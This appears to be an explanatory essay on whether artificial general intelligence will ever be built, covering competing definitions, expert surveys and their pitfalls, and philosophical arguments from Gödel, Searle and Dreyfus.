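# Will AGI ever be built? The case that it will not, and that interest in human-like AI may fade

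## What it means to say that AGI will never be built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, is limited to particular tasks, like a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 in a discussion of fully automated military production and operations, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it around 2002. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Goertzel as recalling that in the 1990s people thought anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was a crank. Several of the largest AI companies now say AGI is their goal, and some of their executives say it has arrived.

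Most AI researchers expect that somebody will build AGI eventually, and they argue mainly about when. A minority say it will never be built. Some of them think that no computer could have general intelligence, some that it would cost too much, and some that people will stop trying. "Never" is harder to define than a date because it depends on what would count as AGI, and because people often treat doubts about one technique or the next ten years as predictions of "never".

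### Four definitions and one system

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of the wage bill, and the charter has no rule on whether physical work such as bricklaying counts.

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they define it differently. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who polled experts in 2012 and 2013, described a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Katja Grace and colleagues, whose surveys are later and larger, ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their definition is much stricter, because HLMI would not have arrived if humans were still better or cheaper in even one occupation.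 They also tell respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, so a machine that nobody chooses to deploy would still qualify.

Togelius (2025), an AI researcher at New York University, has little faith in the concept of AGI. He calls it a convenient fiction, according to NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*, but he has tried to give it the most defensible definition he can. His AGI would do a large majority of economically important tasks, say 90%, excluding those that involve handling physical objects. It would need only a simple prompt or a single example, and it would have to compete with an average professional on speed, cost and quality.

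*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) restores physical tasks to the definition of AGI. Dettmers, who works on efficient neural networks at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, means a machine that could do what people do, including economically useful physical work. This is closer to the original 1997 definition, which covered essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, quotes that definition in its review of the term. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, common definitions dropped physical tasks once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects. AGI then came to mean the ability to do cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at an internet-connected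 computer.

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *The AGI Inquisition* (Monroe, 2026), a hostile account of the reaction, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA both greeted it as the start of the age of AGI. They are wrong under Dettmers's and Grace's definitions, because Astra is software and does not mend pipes or lift patients. Togelius's definition makes it a closer call. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. That would be a serious objection to calling Astra a superintelligence, but Togelius's definition requires only the ability of an average professional, a much lower standard than Goertzel, and includes speed.

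People also disagree about whether existing models meet OpenAI's own definition. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, was basically AGI or at least met that definition. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra edits, replied that it did not. Other definitions are loose enough to make Astra irrelevant. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (LLMs, the kind of program behind ChatGPT) were barely articulate but general, so on his view AGI arrived years ago. Huang used a still more modest test earlier in 2026, R&D World reported: an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He conceded that the odds of 100,000 such agents building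 NVIDIA were zero.

So a prediction that AGI will never be built is nearly safe if AGI must do every task, and nearly absurd if it only has to be general. The prediction is worth arguing about only if today's systems fall short of the definition and the people who expect AGI would accept it. Dettmers's definition probably meets both conditions, though a reader who cares only about office work could accept his whole case without changing their mind.

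### Doing the work and having a mind

None of these definitions includes consciousness, so someone can consistently believe that machines will do every job and that no machine will ever feel anything. Yet people often conflate AGI with consciousness. Agüera y Arcas complains in Musser's article that many people who say "AGI" now mean either superhuman intelligence or something with a soul.

In a dispute from February 2026, a commentary in *Nature* had declared that LLMs already are AGI because they perform well in many domains, with some depth in each. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces this argument to functionalism, the view that a machine which consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Salvaggio would describe intelligence as an inner state, an impulse to produce and resolve doubt. He objects that engineers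 optimised LLMs to give off exactly the outward signs that functionalists look for, so those signs cannot serve as an independent test of whether LLMs are intelligent.

This is a good objection to anyone who infers a mind from fluent text, but it has much less force against OpenAI's definition, which depends only on whether the system can do the work. *The AI Race*, a paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* that is sceptical of current systems, lists self-awareness and consciousness as optional properties of AGI, on the grounds that nobody knows how to assess them in a program or whether intelligence needs them. Consciousness would matter under OpenAI's definition if some task required it, because a machine without it would fail at that task. Anyone who argues this needs to name such a task, so that machines can be tested on it.

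### Large language models and scaling

Much of the present argument concerns LLMs. To build one, engineers start with a neural network, a mass of simple calculating units with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They feed it text and have it predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. After training on trillions of words, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly, which takes a fair amount of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Developers then train it further, rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a program's checks, and connect it to tools such as a web browser or a place to run code.

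Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the prediction error *L* of language models fell smoothly as computation *C* grew, approximately as *L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05). Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about 11%. A bold interpretation of such results is the scaling hypothesis, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes as the idea that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience on a large enough scale. Kaplan's result does not establish this by itself, because it relates computation to errors in predicting text and does not measure how far lower error improves a model's ability to do a job. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of LLMs, adds that scaling laws, like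 Moore's law (the long doubling trend in computer chips), are empirical regularities that can stop holding.

### Doubts about LLMs, about dates and about AGI

Marcus doubts the method and schedule for building AGI, though news stories tend to cast him as a man who thinks AGI is a fantasy. In a keynote at the Royal Society in October 2025, which R&D World covered after it went online in March 2026, he called LLMs deeply flawed imitators and said that they often fail on things unlike those in their training data. He then said that AGI "might not even be the right goal, at least right now", which leaves open that it could be the right goal later. He wants systems with several specialised parts, and his favourite example is AlphaFold 3, a DeepMind program that only predicts the structure of molecules.

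Yann LeCun and François Chollet belong with him. LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, regards LLMs as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence and left Meta to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. But he has said repeatedly that machines will one day surpass people. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, on which early LLMs did badly. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a lab that aims to build AGI by a different route, so he presumably thinks it can be built.

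The people who doubt the goal itself are fewer and less famous. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue in a 2022 book, which had a second edition in 2025, that no mathematical model can capture what a human mind does. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, argues with colleagues that learning human-like intelligence from data is computationally intractable. In September 2026, after Astra's release, Monroe still counted her among the prominent critics and described the online abuse that she and others were receiving. Peter Denning, a computer scientist, thinks that machines cannot acquire the large part of human skill that nobody can put into words.

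What separates the two groups is easier to see once the three claims stand apart:

- "Not with today's methods" means that LLMs will not become AGI, however much anyone scales them.
- "Not soon" means that AGI will not arrive within some stated period.
- "Never" means that it will not arrive at all.

"Never" implies both of the other claims, but neither of them implies "never", and neither implies the other. A person could think that scaling works but that building the chips and power stations will take fifty years. Another could think that LLMs are hopeless but that the missing idea is a year off. The *New York Times* article excerpted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* also separates method from timing. It says that many scientists believe AGI needs a new idea, that the idea could arrive tomorrow, and that the industry would then need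 years to develop it. *AGI is not a milestone* gives the more specific example of a much improved version of OpenAI's o3, which still could not pick up new skills from experience without an explicit update to its training. Building systems that learn on the fly is an open research problem, which is a reason to doubt the current design but gives little support to the view that no design will work.

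People may confuse the claim that AGI is far off with the claim that it will never be built because both seem to imply that nobody need worry yet. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of such doubts that sets out to rebut them, discusses "too far off to matter" and "impossible" under separate headings and rejects both as grounds for complacency. The claims also differ in how they can be tested. A prediction that AGI won't be built within ten years can be checked after ten years, whereas no date can confirm that it will never be built, and only a working machine that people agree is AGI could refute that claim.

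### Three ways to get "never"

The claim that AGI is impossible is about computers. Landgrebe, Smith and Denning doubt that a programmed machine can have general intelligence, however much effort goes into building it. They don't dispute that a physical object can have it, since human brains do.

The impracticality claim accepts that AGI is possible but holds that building it would take more resources than is practical. Dettmers is its clearest recent proponent. In the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he debated Dan Fu of the University of California San Diego, who believes that AGI will happen. Dettmers stressed physical limits, above all those on moving data between memory and processor, and Fu answered that developers still waste much of the performance of the hardware they have. Dettmers still sees AI as useful, and in the same conversation he urged listeners to use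 AI agents or be left behind.

The abandonment claim is that people could build AGI but will not finish it. They might lose interest, find that specialised systems serve them better, or decide against it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, who objects that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it. His objection makes sense only if people can still choose whether to build it. No longer using the term "AGI" is weaker evidence of abandonment than stopping the work itself. When Altman published new principles for OpenAI in April 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that they put less weight on AGI than the 2018 charter had, yet OpenAI's *Our principles* still mentions working with "other AGI efforts".

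These routes fit into one formula, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(built) = P(possible) × P(affordable | possible) × P(pursued to success | possible and affordable)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone puts the three factors at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75. The product is 0.57, which leaves 0.43 for "never":

| Route to "never" | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | 1 − 0.95 | 0.05 |
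| Impracticality | 0.95 × (1 − 0.80) | 0.19 |
| Abandonment | 0.95 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.75) | 0.19 |

This imaginary person is almost sure that AGI is possible but still puts the probability that it will never be built above 0.4. Refuting every impossibility argument would raise their estimate that it will be built only from 0.57 to 0.60, but a sound proof of impossibility would reduce it to zero, whatever the other numbers were. Van Rooij's argument involves both of the first two factors: a suitable program may exist as a mathematical object, but if finding it takes more steps than any computer could ever perform, the second factor is practically zero.

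The last factor in the formula is the chance that people keep pursuing AGI, given that it is possible and affordable. Many firms and governments would then see the rewards, so this chance should be higher than a general guess at whether enthusiasm for AI will last. The risk of a catastrophe that permanently ends research would lower it.

"Ever" also has no deadline, which makes the later factors harder to lower than they look. If AGI costs too much on today's chips, that supports "not soon". To support "never", the gap would have to stay open whatever later hardware or cheaper methods appear. Loss of interest would also have to be permanent. In November 2021, Bennett (2021) wrote in *The AGI hype train is running out of steam* that AGI was no longer a big buzzword in Silicon Valley. ChatGPT came out a year later, and Bennett has since added a note at the top of the column saying that the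 subject is no longer quiet.

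## How many researchers say "never"

In a 2006 poll, 41% of respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In an October 2026 poll, about 4% said AGI could not be achieved. Opinion may have shifted, but much of the difference comes from how the questions were worded and who was asked. Some of the largest surveys also report their results in a form that cannot show "never" as an answer.

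### Polls that offered "never" as an answer

The 41% comes from AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College. Participants used wireless voting devices to pick the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Fifty people chose "never", fifty chose "more than 50 years", and only 23 expected it sooner. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) lists the number of voters as unknown, but *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) prints the unpublished results, obtained from the organisers.

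The same audience sounded less sceptical on two other questions that day, about when people would understand the brain well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. On the brain's basic operations, 19 of 89 voters (21%) said "never", as did 15 of 110 (14%) on its architecture. If roughly the same people voted each time, some of them believed that we would one day know enough to simulate human thought, but that machines would never simulate every aspect of intelligence. The word "every" may explain this, because believing that machines could never have one particular human trait was enough reason to vote "never". Luke Muehlhauser, whom AI Impacts cites, suggests that some voters may have had consciousness in mind, and adds that many were probably college students. So the 41% is poor evidence about AGI in the sense of a machine that can do people's work.

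Müller and Bostrom's own poll of 2012–13 is more informative. They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. They used their looser definition of HLMI, which covers most professions but not all. Respondents gave the year by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing, and could tick "never" instead at each level. Two people (1.2%) ticked it at the 10% level, seven (4.1%) at 50% and 28 (16.5%) at 90%.

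The last of these figures is easy to misread. Someone who thinks that HLMI has an 85% chance of ever existing will never reach 90% confidence, so they should tick "never" at the 90% level even though they expect HLMI to arrive. Only a "never" at the 10% level comes close to a prediction that nobody will build it. If everyone answered consistently, subtraction shows how likely each respondent thought it was that HLMI would ever exist:

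| Chance that HLMI will ever exist | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 2 | 1.2% |
| 10% to 50% | 5 | 2.9% |
| 50% to 90% | 21 | 12.4% |
| 90% or more | 142 | 83.5% |

Hardly anyone thought HLMI was close to impossible, though about one in six gave "never" more than a 10% chance. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so their median date for a 90% chance, 2075, describes only the people who named a year. Counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any date would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the named years.

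In the same questionnaire, Müller and Bostrom also listed research approaches that might contribute to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". But only seven had ticked "never" at the 50% level. At least some of the 30 presumably misread the option, and the small counts in the table could contain similar errors.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, got a higher share of "never" answers in March 2016. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his single question to 193 of its fellows, researchers it elected for sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that, of the 80 who replied, 25% answered "never", 67.5% "in more than 25 years", 7.5% in 10 to 25 years, and none sooner.

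But Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which he defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Anyone who expects such a machine should also expect AGI, at least if the definition of AGI excludes physical work. So at most roughly 25% of that sample could have said "never" to AGI. The true share was probably a good deal lower, since a researcher could easily expect a machine as capable as an ordinary professional but doubt that any machine will far outdo the best scientists.

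The October 2026 poll did ask about AGI. Cybernews, a news site, questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report on the poll, 3.9% (four people) said AGI could not be achieved, and another 22.3% said it already existed.

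Even if the 103 were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 10%. "Cannot be achieved" also fits the claim that AGI is impossible much better than the claim that people will give up on it, because a researcher who thinks AGI is possible but will be abandoned had no obvious reason to choose that answer.

### Doubts about scaling and inevitability

A much more famous figure comes from a survey that accompanied the AAAI's 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder, the panel consisted of 24 experienced researchers who covered 17 topics, and 475 people answered the survey. Of the respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

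This is a doubt about method, as Fortune (2025) made clear when it reported the result. The headline of *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (Ticong, 2025) was less careful, stating that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal". The article's text specifies that they meant with existing technology, but someone who read only the headline would think that three quarters of the field had said "never".

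The Cybernews poll gives some idea of how wrong that inference could be, because its respondents answered both questions. Playtech reports that 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, more than thirteen times the share who said it could not be achieved. Most of those who expected current methods to fall short must have thought some other method could work.

In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents would also put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI (quoted in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). This has some bearing on the abandonment claim, because if most researchers would rather work on something else, AGI has less support in the field than company announcements suggest. But respondents could hold this preference and still expect others to build AGI. The two aims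 also overlap, since a company could build AGI while trying to make its products safe and useful.

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London put a different question to 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. Just over half (51%) agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance could reasonably disagree that it is inevitable, and so could someone who thinks that governments ought to prevent it and might succeed. The researchers who would say "never" should all be among the 24%, but the survey doesn't show how many of them there are.

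The researchers also did not define AGI, and they warn that the answers depend on what each respondent took it to mean. The disagreement does seem connected to a wider attitude to the field. When asked what worried them most about AI, 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable named hype, compared with 2% of those who did.

### Surveys that ask for a date

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known series of surveys since 2016. The latest results come from its fourth survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The combined forecast gave HLMI, under the strict definition that covers every task, a 50% chance by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey.

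The way AI Impacts combines answers makes it hard to find the share of sceptics in this series. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain the method for the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers and averaged the curves. A gamma distribution is a smooth curve whose total probability starts at zero and rises towards 100% over time.

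Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 20% chance within 10 years, 35% within 20 and 45% within 40, and privately believes the chance will level off at 50%, because if nobody has built it by then, nobody will. The gamma curve fitted to these answers must rise to 100%, so it represents this person as certain that HLMI will eventually arrive. The average of thousands of such curves also rises to 100%. Sceptics make the forecast later, but readers cannot get the probability of "never" from it.

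Small changes in wording also change the forecasts a lot. AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, which sounds nearly the same as asking when machines will be able to do every task. According to Portfolio, the latest survey's 50% date for full automation of occupations was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. The gap was larger in 2023, when the dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for occupations, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why.

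Changing only the form of the question also had a large effect in the 2023 survey. Respondents who named the year when HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Since the same survey can support either a near or a distant date, it would be unwise to treat a late date as a sign that researchers secretly mean "never".

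### What an 80% chance before 2100 implies

The Forecasting Research Institute's questions do allow the answer "never". The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

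For the panel, AGI meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it ever does. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

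To get an overall probability for a given year, multiply the two numbers:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050 | before 2100) ≈ 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). The experts' figures imply a chance of around 40% that AGI will be built by 2050, although the institute's heading refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

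These products are approximate, because the median of the first answers and the median of the second may belong to different people. Three imaginary experts show how far off the result can be:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, given before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Expert B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Expert C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

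Multiplying the two medians gives 0.40, but the middle expert puts the chance by 2050 at 0.16. Other combinations of answers would push the true median above 0.40. The correct method is to multiply each person's two answers, then take the median of the products.

The remaining 20% covers several outcomes besides "never". AGI might arrive in 2120. A laboratory might build it and keep it off the market, or it might cost ten times as much as human labour. The panelists might also fail to agree that a system qualifies, which is quite possible given the current disagreement over whether AGI already exists. Anyone who trusts the panel's judgement and gives these outcomes some weight must therefore put the probability of "never" below 20%. With a definition that includes physical work, such as Dettmers's, the probability could be higher.

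The question is about what panelists will agree on, so it is also a forecast of opinion, and this has caused confusion before. According to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected an earlier report that had presented such an answer as a plain probability. In the corrected text, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI in 2030 most closely resembles a rapid-progress scenario. The median also doesn't show how many people hold an extreme view, since it would still be 80% if a tenth of the panel had answered zero.

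### What respondents had to assume

Many of these questionnaires require respondents to assume that no catastrophe happens, so someone who expects a nuclear war to end AI research for good has to answer as if the war will not occur.

Two smaller surveys also have such a condition. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 responses at a conference in 2011, and Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts at about the same time, of whom 20 gave full numerical answers. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) records the wording of Kruel's question, which goes furthest of all. The conditions compare as follows:

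| Survey | What respondents had to assume |
|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | No condition |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | No global catastrophe halts progress |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | "Beneficial political and economic development", and no global catastrophe halts progress |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Science continues "without major negative disruption" |
| Etzioni, 2016 | No condition |
| AI Impacts, 2023, on HLMI | Science continues "without major negative disruption" |
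| Grace and colleagues, 2023, on full automation of labour | No such condition |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | No condition |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | No condition in the published question |

The condition removes catastrophe from the answers, but its effect on other kinds of abandonment is less clear. Respondents might disagree about whether a worldwide ban on AGI is a major negative disruption or sensible policy. Science could also continue without disruption while everyone who now works on AGI loses interest and moves to narrower systems, so a respondent who expects that could still give a low probability.

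By telling respondents to ignore adoption, AI Impacts also steered them away from considering what people will choose. For its questions on 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, it told them to ignore even whether a laboratory would choose to build the system, so those forecasts almost entirely exclude the possibility that people will abandon the work.

These instructions raise the last factor in the formula for P(built), the chance that people pursue AGI to success. A respondent might give HLMI a 95% chance if science continues undisturbed, but also see a 10% chance of a disruption that ends the research permanently. Their overall estimate would be 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, but the survey would record 95%. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, the missing condition might make the dates for full automation somewhat later, but respondents would have to expect a lot of disruption for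 this to explain a gap of more than half a century.

### Who answers and who declines

AI Impacts invites researchers who have published in any of six AI conferences and journals. This is a reasonable way to find people who build AI systems, but a philosopher such as Barry Smith gets no invitation unless he publishes there. People who think a field's central ambition is hopeless are also less likely to join it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of expert surveys, which may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can do.

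Where respondents work creates a bias in the opposite direction. The leading AI companies publish less than they used to at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks these companies' staff are probably under-represented. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

Company researchers seem to expect more from AI than academics do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier laboratories. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. Anthropic published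 that survey itself, and its employees' confidence is unsurprising because they chose to work at an AI company. Neither comparison is directly about "never", but they make it likely that fewer laboratory staff than professors would say it in a poll.

Only 31% of the people Müller and Bostrom invited to take their survey responded, and the rate varied widely between groups. 65% of the participants at two conferences on AGI answered, but only 29% of the 100 most-cited AI authors and 10% of a Greek AI association did. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 responses. One of those who refused was Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*. He told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and objected that even formulating it was a waste of time. A count of "never" answers ought to include people with his views.

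To check whether sceptics had been avoiding their survey, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to take part. Three did, and their answers showed no sign that sceptics had been staying away. But three is a very small sample, and the opinions of the 25 who still refused matter most here.

Grace and colleagues had a better defence against selection bias in 2023. They paid respondents, revealed little about the subject beforehand and found that most groups replied at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. Still, only 15% of the people they contacted answered, and in the fourth survey the rate was 10%.

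Because so many people did not reply, the true figure depends mostly on the non-respondents. Suppose that 10% of those invited reply to a survey and 4% of them say "never", while 10% of the non-respondents would say it, two and a half times the rate. The share among everyone invited would then be 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 10%, or 9.4%. For the overall share to reach the 41% from AI@50, about 45% of the non-respondents would have to believe that AGI will never come. The response checks don't suggest a difference that large.

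## Arguments that human thought is not computation or cannot be put into a computer

Most people who expect AGI assume that thinking is a kind of computation, so a computer could do it. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* attacks that assumption and traces it to Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who proposed in the 1930s that one general-purpose machine could perform every calculation people would naturally call computable. On this reasoning, if such a machine can model the brain well enough, programmers should be able to make it act like a mind.

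Some critics argue that mathematics proves human minds can do something no program can. Others think much of human skill will never get into a computer because nobody can write it down.

### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas put forward the mathematical argument in 1961, and the mathematician Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules from which a computer could derive theorems. A formal system is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation.

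In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a statement G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because F can verify its own proofs. That amounts to proving that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, so G is true.

Lucas and Penrose use this result roughly as follows:

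1. Suppose that some computer program could prove exactly the arithmetical statements that a human mathematician could ever prove. The program amounts to a formal system, F.
2. The mathematician's reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its statement G, and G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning, and so can prove G.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that the program cannot, which contradicts step 1. No such program exists.

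The main reply is that the mathematician cannot get as far as step 4. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that conditional statement too. What F cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem, is its own consistency:

F proves: (F is consistent) → G

F does not prove: F is consistent

The mathematician has to know that F is consistent to get from the conditional to G. But F is supposed to match everything she could prove, so she would have to show that her own reasoning is consistent. If she can't, she and the program are in the same position. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper was published.

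Mathematicians have good grounds for thinking that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. They would have much weaker grounds for thinking the same of F, which might be as complicated as a full description of a brain. They have also been wrong about simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from logic, and he was confident in his axioms until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902, when his second volume was at the printer's, to point out a contradiction in them.

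Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they could establish in principle once they had done so. This answer deals with careless slips, but it doesn't show that an idealised, error-free mathematician could recognise the program that matched her and verify that it was consistent. Gödel himself concluded only from his theorems that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are arithmetical problems that no human mind can ever solve. He believed the first, but he didn't claim to have proved it.

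William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. He says no such argument has been generally accepted, unlike Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. He concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI won't match human intelligence. His point about logic seems right, but the lack of a proof that AGI is impossible does little to show that anyone can build it.

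Even a sound version of the Lucas–Penrose argument would not affect most of the AGI debate. It would show that no program has exactly a human's powers of mathematical proof, but no occupation requires people to prove the Gödel statement for their own minds. A machine that couldn't do so might still do all of an engineer's work. Penrose also proposes that brains exploit physics that no computer can simulate. If this were true, it would matter much more, because ordinary thinking might also depend on the ability that computers lack.

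### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to look up which symbols to copy out in reply, and his answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. The man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

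Many philosophers reply that the man and the rulebook together might understand Chinese even though the man alone does not. This dispute hardly matters to whether anyone can build AGI, because Searle's story assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it can't show that a machine this capable is impossible.

### Dreyfus on bodies, backgrounds and rules

Hubert Dreyfus did argue about what computers can do. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him as a consultant in the mid-1960s, and he wrote a report for it called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. According to *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020), the leaders of RAND's AI project thought the report was nonsense and opposed publishing it, but it became the most requested report in RAND's history. Dreyfus expanded it into *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

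Programmers at the time represented knowledge as logical statements. *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* gives the example of a hammer, which such a program might describe as a steel cylinder of a certain width that weighs 22 ounces, has a complex shape attached to one end, and can drive nails. A carpenter at work is rarely aware of these facts. Dreyfus took from Martin Heidegger the idea that people understand a hammer mainly by using it, in a culture where other people use hammers and build things.

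A longer list of facts would not solve the problem, because the program would still need a way to determine which facts matter. A hammer's weight is irrelevant when the house is on fire, unless someone needs to break a window. A programmer could add a rule to cover fires, but the program would then need another rule for when the fire rule applies, and so on. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing give them a background against which some things stand out as important. Computers have no body, childhood or cultural practice, so he thought they could not acquire intelligence.

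He and his brother Stuart also described how people acquire skills. A beginner follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a given speed. With practice, the learner moves through three more levels (advanced beginner, competent and proficient) and becomes an expert, who responds to whole situations without consulting rules. When experts try to state the rules they use, they tend to fall back to a lower level. The brothers concluded that expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists dictated, would not perform as well as the specialists.

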